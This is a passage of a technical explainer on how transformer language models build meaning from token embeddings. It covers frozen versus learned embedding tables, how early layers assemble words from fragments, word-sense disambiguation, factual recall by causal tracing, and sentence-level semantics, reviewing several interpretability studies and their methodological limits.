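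The frozen models learned to produce coherent text, and in the pair that Bochkov plotted, the training loss followed almost the same curve with and without a learned table. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the frozen 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 22.29%, while the matching model with a learned table scored 11.37%. Bochkov attributes this gap to "representational interference" between what a token looks like and what it means, both of which a learned table has to store.

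The MMLU scores can't support that claim. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, and both models did worse. A score of 11% looks more like trouble with the answer format than a lack of knowledge. Two other frozen models, which used Mistral Nemo's vocabulary, scored 8.0% and 5.1% on the astronomy questions, below all three models with learned tables. Interference may well exist in some settings. In the remainder task of Yao and colleagues, every answer is equally likely whichever number comes first, so early training pushes all the number rows in the same direction and makes them harder to tell apart. Fixed random rows did better there at first, but this is a toy task, chosen because the simplest statistics are useless for it.

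Pictures of characters also carry a little meaning, because related words such as "walk" and "walked" look alike. Bochkov also tried pictures of random noise, and that model learned too, but five to ten times more slowly. In a follow-up, *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026), Bochkov replaced the pictures with each token's number in the vocabulary, written as 16 binary digits and repeated to fill the vector. A second version scrambled the digits by a fixed rule. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026), also by Bochkov, repeated the experiment with larger models and 100 billion training tokens.

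| Fixed input | Size with a learned table | Measure | Learned table | Fixed input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of characters | 0.5 billion | MMLU (guessing: 25%) | 11.37% | 22.29% |
| 16-digit codes | 0.54 billion | Perplexity on new text (lower is better) | 2.44 | 2.36 and 2.39 |
| 16-digit codes | 1.8 billion | HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues (guessing: 25%) | 57.79% | 51.44% to 53.34% |
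| 16-digit codes | 1.8 billion | LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 47.72% | 42.29% to 44.52% |

In the 0.54-billion-parameter comparison, the differences are smaller than the spread between three training runs of the same model, so neither version is clearly better. In the larger comparison, the model with the learned table scores higher. Each version was trained only once, but the gap of four or five points on HellaSwag is many times the test's sampling error. The loss of the table's parameters doesn't fully explain the gap. One fixed-code model got an extra layer, which made up for about two thirds of the lost parameters, and it still reached only 52.85% on HellaSwag and 42.85% on LAMBADA.

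The experiments in Bochkov's 2025 paper show that a transformer can learn to use language without an embedding table that encodes meaning. The paper concludes more broadly that semantics is not a property of the embedding matrix, but one of its own plots suggests that ordinary models' tables do encode meaning. In Mistral Nemo's learned table, numbers tend to lie close to other numbers, and the same is true of professions and animals. The 2026 papers claim less, and the later one describes a learned table as one useful but not necessary place for a model to store facts about words.

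Both sets of results can be explained by usable information, meaning the information that a given probe or layer can extract. A learned row and a 16-digit code both identify the token exactly, so they contain the same total information about its meaning. But a linear probe on the code has only 16 weights and a constant, far too few to pick out the colour words from 49,152 tokens numbered without regard to meaning. With a learned table, the first layer can read such categories directly. Without one, some layer has to compute them from the code, which presumably takes up capacity that the learned-table model can use for something else.

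### How closely deeper layers follow static vectors

If the rows matter, we would expect the layers above to resemble them for a while, as nostalgebraist's measurements on GPT-2 suggested.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, made a related comparison across the layers of 23 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their static vectors came from Word2Vec and GloVe rather than the models' own embedding tables. These two older methods give each word a single vector based on the words that appear near it. They put about 300 words into short prompts such as "Thinking of the following concept: …", took the vector at the word's position from each layer, and calculated how similar every pair of words was. They scored how well this pattern of similarities matched the pattern in the static vectors. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating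 or rescaling either set of vectors doesn't change it.

At every depth, two language models matched each other considerably better than either matched Word2Vec or GloVe, and the gap widened in later layers. Words with many close neighbours in Word2Vec also matched the static vectors better at every depth than more isolated words did. Context shifted these words less, with a correlation between neighbourhood density and size of shift of −0.22 to −0.32 in four of the models. The results suggest that deeper layers share a structure that a single vector per word doesn't capture. They don't measure how quickly a model moves away from its own input embeddings, because Word2Vec and GloVe are only stand-ins for those.

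Lee and colleagues found more direct evidence that the geometry of a model's own matrices extends into its layers. They used 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map from the unembedding matrix of one model to that of another in the same family. They then applied the map to steering vectors, which are directions that make a behaviour such as flattery more or less likely when added to a hidden layer. The mapped vectors worked in the second model, even though its hidden layers had a different number of dimensions, so a map fitted only to tokens is roughly right for hidden layers too. However, the Llama-3-8B model they steered has separate unembedding and input matrices, so the result is not evidence about the input embeddings.

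### Three difficult tokens

An input embedding is best understood as a prior, a guess about a token's meaning before seeing its neighbours. The guess is good for "Tuesday", but the meanings of other tokens are harder to guess without context.

"Orange" has a single lower-case row in RoBERTa for the colour and the fruit. Its cluster is a mixture, with "chocolate", "wooden", "purple" and "tomato" also near the centre. The formula for the shortest route shows how this comes about. If a share p of the occurrences of "orange" refer to the fruit, then

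φ(orange) = p · φ(fruit sense) + (1 − p) · φ(colour sense)

Because Uᵀφ is linear in φ, training pushes the row towards the same weighted average of the two senses. The row can be closer to the more frequent sense, but only later layers can use the context to select one.

Lee and colleagues give some examples of function words and fragments from GPT-2-medium. They took each token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted the directions needed to explain 95% of the variation among them. Tokens that needed fewer directions generally had neighbours with more in common, although the counts fell in a narrow range and the researchers judged what the neighbours had in common by reading examples.

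| Token | Directions needed | Some of its nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| But | 569 | Yet, However, nevertheless, challeng |
| East | 596 | Eastern, West, Northeast, heast |
| Random vector | 605 | ranch, aval, Station, sig |
| oit | 635 | Ire, mathemat, krit, FontSize |

The neighbours of "But" are mostly words that introduce a contrast. In RoBERTa, "But" shares a cluster with "The", "And", "It" and "That", which have little in common except being short grammatical words that often begin sentences. An embedding row can evidently hold a function word's general role, but not which two things a particular "but" contrasts, since those differ from sentence to sentence.

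The fragment "heast" hardly occurs outside "northeast" and "southeast", and its embedding is close to that of "East". The embedding of "oit" is not close to that of any similarly related word. The same averaging probably explains the difference, because training pushes a fragment in a consistent direction if it belongs to a few related words, but in conflicting directions if it belongs to many unrelated ones. RoBERTa has a cluster of fragments that often end place names, such as "ville" and "ford".

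Llama-2-7B splits "northeastern" into tokens that include "n", "ort" and "he". The embedding row for "ort" is probably similar to the row for "oit". The tokenizer may also use "ort" in words such as "abort", "mortgage" and "cohort", so its row is unlikely to contain much about compass directions, and the rows for "n" and "he" should contain even less. The early layers therefore have to assemble the meaning of "northeastern" from its tokens.

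## How the first layers assemble words from fragments

In detokenization, early layers combine fragments such as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" into a representation of the whole word. This representation usually forms at the last fragment, where attention can reach all the others.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, trace the term "detokenization" to work from 2022 on neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split in two. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, then searched for similar neurons in Pythia, a family of open models. They chose 21 compounds such as "social security" and looked for MLP neurons that responded to a compound but not to either of its words elsewhere. Many neurons seemed almost perfect at this, but when the researchers tested them on much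 more text, each also responded to many unrelated phrases. For example, one responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

Three such neurons all respond to "social security" but differ in their other triggers, so the sum of their activations was almost always higher for "social security" than for anything else. The model can therefore represent far more words and phrases than it has neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. Gurnee and colleagues think that merging tokens in this way is one of the main functions of early layers. Their probes don't show which component combines the tokens, and finding out requires intervening on the model.

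### The same word, whole and split

Llama-2-7B has a single token for "table", but an experimenter can also feed it "ta" and "ble". Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used this to get a standard of comparison. They ran thousands of common words both whole and split, and measured how close the split version came to the whole one:

canonicity = cosine similarity between the stream at the last fragment and the stream at the single token, both after layer 30

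The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Busigin and Pinter count layers from 0, so layer 30 is the second to last of the model's 32, and layer 1 is the second to run. They stopped before the final layer because it changes the vector to predict the next token.

Canonicity tracked the model's behaviour well. Among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's most likely next token was the same as for the whole word in 78% of cases, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

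For example, when "advanced" is split as "ad + vanced", the model predicts continuations such as "technology", much as it does after the whole word. When the split is "advance + d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". The table gives three more words, from among those with the largest gaps between their best and worst splits.

| Word | Better split (canonicity) | Worse split (canonicity) | Likeliest next token after the whole word / better split / worse split |
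|---|---|---|---|
| shown | sh + own (0.96) | show + n (0.29) | in / in / ights |
| median | med + ian (0.92) | media + n (0.26) | household / et / ation |
| cried | c + ried (0.92) | cr + ied (0.29) | out / out / ie |

A lone "d" or "n" can belong to very many words, and its embedding presumably does little to narrow them down. Splits such as "advance + d" and "show + n" may therefore be harder than a person would probably expect, given that they separate a verb from its ending.

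However, a strange continuation doesn't prove that the model has missed the word's meaning. According to *Broken Tokens?* (2025), base models and instruction-tuned models both pick up the meaning of unusual splits, but only instruction-tuned models continue them fluently. Llama-2-7B is a base model, which may explain its strange continuations. Busigin and Pinter also note that a model might represent a split word in a different but equally workable form, which would count as a partial failure under canonicity.

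### What attention and the MLP each contribute

To separate the two blocks, Busigin and Pinter built pairs of split words that share one fragment. In each pair, one split works and the other fails, and their canonicities differ by at least 0.30.

"Po + or" works (0.91) and "err + or" fails (0.48). The last fragment is the same, so the two runs start with identical vectors at "or", and any difference there must come from the first fragment by way of attention. The experimenters saved the output of layer 1's attention block at "or" in the "po + or" run. They then ran "err + or", substituted the saved vector at the same place, and let the model finish. Finally, they checked how close the result at layer 30 was to "poor", and expressed this as a share of the distance between failure and success:

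gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

Averaged over 6,409 such pairs, similarity to the successful word rose from 0.44 to 0.69. An unpatched successful split scores 0.91, so the patch closed 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component at any layer. The share of cases in which the most likely next token matched that of the intact successful word also rose, from 3.5% to 27.6%. Patching in a vector from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9%.

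Attention carries information between neighbouring words all the time, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiment with ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". A phrase has no single-token version to compare against, so they measured closeness to the other run instead. On that measure, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for phrases and 50.8% for split words.

The other 6,254 pairs share the first fragment, as in "fo + lder" (0.94) and "fo + od" (0.51). Here the attention patch closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the output of layer 1's MLP closed 53%. Attention brings information about the same "fo" in both runs, and its outputs are nearly identical (average cosine 0.95), so swapping them changes little. The 1% therefore doesn't show that "folder" can do without attention, but it does show that the attention output contains no general signal that a word has been assembled successfully.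 The MLP determines the outcome in these pairs when it combines "fo" with the fragment that follows.

Most of the attention effect comes from three heads in layer 1. Head 27 alone closes 17% of the gap, heads 24 and 28 together close 7%, and all three together close 39%, well above the sum. Their output is still only slightly aligned with the embedding of the intended word, such as "poor", with an average cosine of 0.053. Removing layer 1's MLP output at the last fragment lowers canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing layer 0's MLP output there has a similar effect, even though nothing useful has arrived from the first fragment by then, so that MLP presumably prepares the last fragment for later processing.

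By layer 2, the residual stream at the last position already indicates whether the model will assemble the word from its fragments. Busigin and Pinter took the splits in the top and bottom fifths for canonicity and computed the direction from the average failed vector to the average successful one. Given one successful and one failed split, this direction ranked them correctly 94% of the time. Predicting whether the model will assemble the word is much easier than identifying the word, and leaving out the middle three fifths made the prediction easier still.

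### How attention finds the right fragment

In these experiments the sequence contained only a start marker and the fragments, so a head could attend to almost nothing else. In ordinary text, a head updating "iens" has to favour "sap" over hundreds of other tokens. Kamoda and colleagues showed, without running the model, that much of this preference is built into the weights of the first attention layer in the smallest GPT-2.

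GPT-2 adds a position vector p to each token's embedding e before normalisation divides the sum by its standard deviation σ. Substituting this into the formula for a head's attention score, from current token i to earlier token j, gives six terms:

score(i, j) = (eᵢWeⱼ + pᵢWpⱼ + eᵢWpⱼ + pᵢWeⱼ) / (σᵢσⱼ) + (b·eⱼ + b·pⱼ) / σⱼ

W combines the head's query and key matrices, and b comes from a constant in the query. Apart from the scaling, the first term depends only on the two tokens, so Kamoda and colleagues could calculate it for "iens" against all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, "sap" scored highest and "Al" second, and these complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". The same head connects "Jackson" with "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", so it evidently links tokens across word boundaries too. The terms containing only position vectors are larger for nearby tokens. Together, the two effects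 direct attention to fragments that are nearby and likely to belong to the same word.

Something must also weaken this attention when a word is already whole, but the analysis does not explain what. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in Llama-2-7B. In the first two or three layers, the second token of a two-token word attended strongly to the first, considerably more than a whole word attended to the word before it. After that, attention to the first token fell by up to 90%, to below the level for whole words.

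### Longer words and other models

Words with more fragments take more layers to assemble, but not proportionally more. Busigin and Pinter copied the entire residual stream at the last fragment from a successful run into a failed one, one layer at a time, and recorded the layer at which this closed 80% of the gap between the runs. In Llama-2-7B, this was layer 2 for words of two fragments, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six.

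Part of the explanation is that the middle fragments pass information along. In "ant + ic + ipa + tion" and "part + ic + ipa + tion", only the first fragment differs. Overwriting the successful run's vectors at the middle positions with those from the failed run lowers canonicity at the end, so these positions must carry information about the first fragment. Each position matters for two or three layers, and those layers are about one deeper for each fragment further along the word. Overwriting all the middle positions at layer 2 lowered canonicity by 9% in three-fragment words and 21% in five-fragment words. In five-fragment words, the drop from overwriting them together was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from overwriting each separately, so the positions partly compensate for one another.

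The same division between attention and MLP appeared in all twelve models tested. How many layers the process takes varies a good deal, as seven of them show:

| Model | Position method | Layers | Gap closed by layer 1 | Layer that reaches 80% with 2 / 3 / 4 fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | RoPE | 28 | 82.8% | 1 / 2 / 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | RoPE | 32 | 60.5% | 2 / 5 / 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RoPE | 26 | 51.9% | 2 / 4 / 5 |
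| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 51.0% | 5 / 10 / 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned | 24 | 4.0% | 5 / 8 / 11 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned | 32 | 15.7% | 10 / 13 / 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 2.3% | 7 / 14 / 17 |

RoPE rotates queries and keys so that their dot product depends on the distance between two positions, and ALiBi lowers attention scores in proportion to that distance. Learned position embeddings, as in GPT-2, give each position its own vector. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head can easily find the previous position when distance is built in, but that with learned embeddings it must compute this from two absolute positions, which takes extra layers.

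Their explanation fits all twelve models but remains untested. GPT-J-6B needs one layer and OPT-6.7B needs ten, although they are similar in size and use the same tokenizer, so size alone can't explain the difference. But no two of the twelve models differ only in their position method, and this pair also differs in training text, among other things. The weight analysis shows that the first attention layer of the smallest GPT-2 already favours the right fragments. If that model behaves like its larger relatives, though, the GPT-2 XL figures imply that most of the assembly happens several layers later.

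All of this evidence comes from English words that a tokenizer normally leaves whole. Llama-2-7B normally splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", so the word has no canonical single-token form. Information about "n" could plausibly reach "astern" partly through "ort" and "he", but Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that their method can't test such words. The results may not carry over to other languages either. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that tolerance of unusual splits varies widely with the language, the model and the task.

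### Retrieval or composition

In Busigin and Pinter's view, the MLP composes the word by calculating a new vector from the attention signal and the last fragment. Kaplan and colleagues favour the view that the MLP uses the gathered fragments to retrieve the word from an "inner lexicon", a store of words in its weights that extends beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary.

The first experiment tested whether Llama-2-7B distinguishes words from non-words. It used 10,000 words of two to four tokens, along with nonsense words made by shuffling those tokens while keeping typical endings at the end. A simple classifier could tell the two apart with up to 89% accuracy from the last token's vector but only 61% from the second-to-last token's, so the distinction depends on the word being complete.

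To test whether the vector identifies the particular word, they used Patchscopes, a form of activation patching that gets a model to put a vector's content into words. They ran a multi-token word in context and saved the vector at its last token. Then they gave the model the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" with the saved vector in place of X. If the model writes out all the tokens of the original word, that one vector must have been enough to identify it. This worked for 64% of words with vectors from layers 5 to 7, and for 77.4% with a vector from at least one layer. The remaining words may be missing from the inner lexicon.

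Patchscopes is valuable because it works on words like "northeastern". A model's success at repeating such a word shows that the vector contains the word's identity, but not necessarily its meaning.

The evidence for retrieval comes from ablations. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and looked for the MLP outputs closest to the embedding of the whole word. They could read 85% of the words from the residual stream before removing those outputs, in about 5% of layers, and 18% afterwards. Removing the same number of MLP outputs at random made little difference. The test is somewhat circular, because they used closeness to the same embedding both to choose which outputs to remove and to judge whether a word could be read. Another of their experiments avoids this by asking the model for the capitals of countries whose names were split. Accuracy was 88% with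 the MLPs intact, 74% after random removals and 41% after removing the outputs that matched the country's name. So these outputs help the model recall a fact about the country, not just repeat its name.

Busigin and Pinter's main argument against lookup comes from a scaling test. They multiplied layer 1's MLP output at the last fragment by a factor α between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1 and then declined. They argue that this rules out retrieval of a discrete entry, which would have produced a step or threshold.

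The test probably can't rule out that the MLP retrieves a finished vector. Suppose it did retrieve a vector m for "poor" and add it to the stream h. The experiment would then produce h + αm, whose direction also changes smoothly with α. Scaling the output shows how the later layers respond to more or less of it, but not how the MLP produced it. A better test would vary the input by blending the attention signals from "err" and "po" in different proportions, then check whether the MLP's output changes gradually or switches from one word to the other.

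The two accounts may also be closer than they sound. One can write a simple MLP as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = σ(k₁·x + b₁)v₁ + σ(k₂·x + b₂)v₂ + … + constant

Each neuron compares the input with a fixed pattern k and adds a fixed vector v, more strongly the better the input matches k. This would be a dictionary if each word had its own neuron. When many neurons match to some degree, as with "social security", adding their vectors together is a continuous calculation that still draws on stored vectors. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft". They believe it combines several vectors for each word and may store a word in more than one layer.

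The experiments also appear to conflict on timing because they test different things. Busigin and Pinter's patching experiments test whether the later layers have enough information to finish the word, and in Llama-2-7B the outcome is largely settled by layer 2. Kaplan and colleagues split single-token words and compared the last fragment's vector with the embedding table, which tests whether the vector already resembles the original word's input embedding. That match peaked only around layer 15, at just over 80%. A vector can carry enough information to finish the word long before it resembles the word's input embedding.

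In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions split into single characters, and counted how many of the normal tokens they could read from the vectors at each layer. They then removed each token's direction from its characters' vectors, from a chosen layer through the last. Accuracy fell substantially when the removal started early but changed little when it started late. In Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of the tokens were readable in the early layers, yet removing token directions from there onward caused most of the loss in accuracy. Most of the other tokens became readable later, when the model no longer seemed to depend on them. In all three models, blocking attention between characters of the same token in the first five layers made fewer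 tokens readable.

However, readability does not reliably predict how much performance different models lose. At its best layer, Qwen2.5-7B had 54% of tokens readable and lost only 2.3 points on an easy science test, while Llama-3.2-3B had 70% readable and lost 35.8 points.

### How local the early layers are

If the first layers mainly assemble words, they might use less of the wider text than later layers do. One test is to cut a long passage down to its last few tokens and measure how much the vector at the last token changes. With passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, keeping only five tokens changed the vectors much less in the early layers than in later ones. Keeping only the last token changed them far more, even after the first layer, so early layers do use nearby tokens.

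The specialisation is only partial. Even with ten tokens left, the vectors usually differed from the originals, and the results don't suggest that the model processes the nearest five tokens before the next five. In the first layer, the vectors for word fragments and less common words hardly changed when only ten tokens remained, while those for punctuation and common words such as "the" changed more. Fragments may need to be combined into words before the wider context is very useful.

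Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, describes long-range processing in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Six of the layer's twelve heads spread their attention over a wide stretch of text, and this attention depends only weakly on what the tokens are. Their combined effect on an MLP neuron is therefore roughly a weighted sum in which each earlier token adds a fixed amount. For one neuron, "favour", "BBC" and "£" push the total in one direction and "color", "mom" and "Texas" push it in the other, so the neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Gibson found at least a hundred context-sensitive neurons using the weights and a single sample text. The analysis covers only positions where the current token is "the", which is already a complete word and doesn't need to be assembled from fragments.

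## What context adds, and at which depth

Most of a word's meaning remains to be determined after the model assembles the word from fragments. The word may have several senses, it may name something the model has learned facts about, and it belongs to a sentence whose meaning also depends on the other words. If meaning built up steadily, information about the word's sense, the related facts and the sentence's meaning should each increase roughly evenly from layer to layer.

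### The sense of an ambiguous word

Early studies of word sense mostly used BERT and its relatives. In *Lost in Context?*, Wang and Zhang (2022) gave BERT pairs of sentences that share a word, and counted the word as having the same sense in both if the cosine similarity of its two vectors was above a threshold. Guessing would score about 50%. Accuracy was 63.5% after the first layer, 65.9% after the fifth, 64.5% after the eleventh and 66.9% after the twelfth and last. The eleven layers after the first added only 3.4 points in total, and accuracy did not rise steadily across them.

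Part of the problem was the use of cosine similarity as the measure. When the word came first in both sentences, its vectors were very similar whatever it meant, and last-layer accuracy fell to 53.5%. Putting "Document :" in front of every sentence raised overall accuracy to 68.3%. In GPT-2's last layer, two uses of a word in the same sense had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.97 for two random words.

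A little arithmetic shows how cosine can hide a distinction that is still there. Suppose the vectors for two senses are (1, 0, c) and (0, 1, c), where c is something that both share. Then

cosine = c² / (1 + c²)

which is 0 when c = 0 and 0.9 when c = 3. The difference between the vectors is (1, −1, 0) in both cases, so a linear probe could still separate the senses.

This may be what happens in late layers. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) traces about 160 homonyms, such as "bank", and about 90 words with newer related senses, such as "mouse", through GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. In all three models, the vectors for a word's two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and then became partly similar again. But the next-token predictions decoded from them with the logit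 lens differed most in the final layers.

To find out whether the late vectors still mattered, they swapped them between the two sentences, one layer at a time, and measured

swap effectiveness = KL(swapped ‖ original) / KL(swapped ‖ source)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The ratio is large when the prediction has moved away from the original sentence's prediction and towards that of the sentence the vector came from. Late swaps did shift predictions in this way. However, a model computes its prediction at a position from the final vector there, so swapping the whole vector near the last layer swaps nearly the whole prediction, whatever the vector contains.

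The choice of sentences is a bigger problem. One pair is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". All three models use a causal mask, so they can't use the words after "bank" when they process it, and its vectors are identical in both sentences at every layer. In other pairs, such as "dark cloud" and "data cloud", the clue comes first. Where the clue comes later, any difference at the ambiguous word must come from something else in the preceding text. The layer curves probably mix the two kinds of pair.

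Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, avoided this by using only nouns with the clue just before them, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". People had rated how related the two uses were in each of 504 sentence pairs. For every layer of the Pythia models, Rivière and Trott calculated how much of the variation in those ratings the cosine distances explained. At each model's best layer, the distances explained 15% for the smallest model (14 million parameters), 52% for the 410-million model and 60% for the 6.9-billion model. The comparable figure for agreement between people was 64%.

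The 410-million-parameter model did best at its last layer, but this need not conflict with a peak in the middle layers. A regression's fit doesn't depend on the overall level of the distances, so the vectors can all move closer together and still keep the pairs in the right order.

Attention heads that link "lamb" to its clue often work much earlier. In the 410-million-parameter model, most of the candidates were in layers 1 to 4, with some in layers 22 to 24. In the smallest model, one head in layer 3 gave the clue 76% of its attention on average. The clue was always the previous word, so a head that always attends one position back would look the same. The heads were therefore also tested on phrases such as "gaseous kind of atmosphere", where the clue is further back. The small model's heads did poorly on such variations, while several in the larger model did well. Ablating the chosen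 heads made the vectors match human ratings less well, particularly in the small model.

### Facts about an entity

The input embeddings for "Space Needle" are unlikely to contain its location. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the place where GPT-2 XL supplies such facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching:

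1. Run "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save every internal vector.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run with one saved vector restored, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

In "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", adding noise to the subject's token embeddings lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the single vector at the subject's last token after layer 15 of 48 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6. The paper concludes that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts once the model has reached the end of the subject's name.

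Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined what those MLPs add in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They decoded the vector at the subject's last token with the unembedding matrix, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and counted how many appeared in text about the subject. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, this share grew with depth, a process they called subject enrichment. Cancelling the early MLP outputs reduced the share by about 88%, whereas cancelling attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. For "Beats Music is owned by", the vector would thus hold many associations with the company, and later attention would retrieve its owner.

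Later work has made these results look less precise. Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs over runs of ten neighbouring layers, which makes the location less exact, and their noisy embeddings are unlike the model's normal inputs. The enrichment measure depends on the logit lens, which often fails in early layers, so some of the apparent growth may be content becoming easier to decode. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that changing weights in layers that causal tracing doesn't pick out can also alter a stored fact. Restoring one vector shows that it is enough to bring back part of the answer, but not that the fact is stored in one place.

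### The meaning of a whole sentence

A sentence's vectors also reflect its grammar, words and language, so its meaning is hard to isolate. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, used translation to isolate meaning in DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. They translated about 2,000 short English sentences into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. They then averaged the vectors of each sentence's six translations, which should cancel much of what is peculiar to each language and leave what the translations share. They called this average the semantic centroid and removed its direction from the vector of the English original, as one removes a probe's direction.

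For grammar, they did the same with an average over unrelated sentences that have the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush".

They then compared each English sentence with an English paraphrase. To score similarity, they found a sentence's nearest neighbour among the originals and ranked that neighbour's paraphrase by its closeness to the sentence's own paraphrase, then repeated this in the other direction. The score is 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated and 1 if nearest neighbours always match. Paraphrase similarity was low in the early layers, high through the central ones, and dropped clearly only at the last layer. Similarity between sentences with matching grammar was above 0.7 at every layer when the vectors preserved word order.

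In DeepSeek-V3, sentence meaning seems to rise at first and then plateau across many layers. In Gemma3-12B, the high stretch came earlier and was followed by a dip. Removing a sentence's semantic centroid reduced paraphrase similarity mostly in the central layers, and much more than removing another sentence's centroid did. It barely changed grammatical similarity.

Two probes gave a similar result. One identified a sentence's grammatical pattern, and the other measured how often the right paraphrase was among the three closest.

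| Removed from the sentence's vector | Grammatical pattern identified | Paraphrase in the closest three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Its own semantic centroid | 85% | 66% |
| Another sentence's semantic centroid | 85% | 83% |
| Its own grammatical centroid | 10% | 90% |
| Another grammatical centroid | 81% | 85% |

These scores show that a single direction per sentence holds much of what identifies its paraphrase, but far from all of it, since the probe still succeeded two times in three without that direction. Because they are the best scores from any layer, we can't tell from them where meaning enters. The two centroids together accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the vectors in the central layers.

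The centroid could also capture something closer to topic than to full meaning. Few of the other sentences are likely to be about following rules, so a vector that holds only the topic might be enough to match "We must carefully observe the rules" with "The rules must be followed with care". A harder test would include sentences that use the same words to describe opposite events, such as "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog". Acevedo and colleagues also did not intervene while the model was generating text, so their results don't show whether the model uses the information that can be read from it.

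### When "the" takes on a topic

Function words such as "the", "of" and "it" have little content of their own, so they are useful for detecting meaning that has come from elsewhere. In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026), Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues used 928 medical paper abstracts to train a linear classifier at each layer to identify the specialty, such as oncology or neurology. One version received the average vector of an abstract's nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and another received the average vector of its function words (determiners, pronouns and prepositions).

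The study used two models without a causal mask, ModernBERT and a large version of BigBird. With a causal mask, "the" could not take up the meaning of its noun, because the noun comes after it.

Accuracy in identifying the specialty was high at content words from the earliest layers, as one would expect if a word like "tumour" reveals it. Accuracy started far lower at function words, where the topic became readable only after most of the network had run. Around layer 19, accuracy rose sharply in both models for both groups of words, but the rise was so much larger for function words that the two groups nearly converged.

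Vallisa and colleagues connect the jump with a change in which tokens lie close together. For each token, they found its nearest neighbour at one layer and looked up that neighbour's rank at a reference layer. With N tokens in the text,

information imbalance = average rank / (N/2)

is near 0 if neighbours stay the same and near 1 if the two layers' neighbourhoods are unrelated. In ModernBERT, determiners moved away from their first-layer neighbours just as the gap in accuracy closed. In BigBird the accuracy gap followed the imbalance too, but there they measured it against the last layer instead of the first.

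They infer that a function word acquires meaning by attaching to the phrase it governs. The classifier can't establish this, because every word in an abstract has the same label. "The" in "the kidney" might have drawn on "kidney", or on a general topic signal that attention had spread to every position. It would help to test whether the vector for "the" identifies the kidney rather than another organ in the same abstract.

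### Merging tokens to test composition

In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) tried to find the layer at which a word or phrase becomes a unit. Their method, Constituent-Aware Pooling, pauses the model at a chosen layer and replaces the vectors of each word, or of each phrase that a parser has identified, with one vector. This can be their average, their sum, the largest value in each dimension, or the last token's vector. The remaining layers then run on the shorter sequence. They reason that merging the tokens should do little harm if the model already treats them as a unit.

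In one task, models had to complete prompts of the form "<definition> is called a". The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on prompts the model had completed correctly before any merging.

| Depth of merging | Llama-3-8B, words, average | Llama-3-8B, words, last token | Qwen2.5-3B, phrases, average | Qwen2.5-3B, phrases, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.0 | 100.0 | 94.4 | 89.2 |
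| 25% | 5.9 | 94.6 | 89.9 | 88.2 |
| 75% | 3.4 | 60.4 | 74.7 | 39.9 |
| 100% | 1.8 | 8.4 | 62.2 | 2.4 |

Averaging the fragments of a word does much less damage a quarter of the way up the model than at the bottom, which is consistent with words forming in early layers. Averaging across a phrase does far more damage. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that no particular layer composes meaning. They propose that training to predict the next token favors keeping information about individual tokens separate and combining it late, over many layers.

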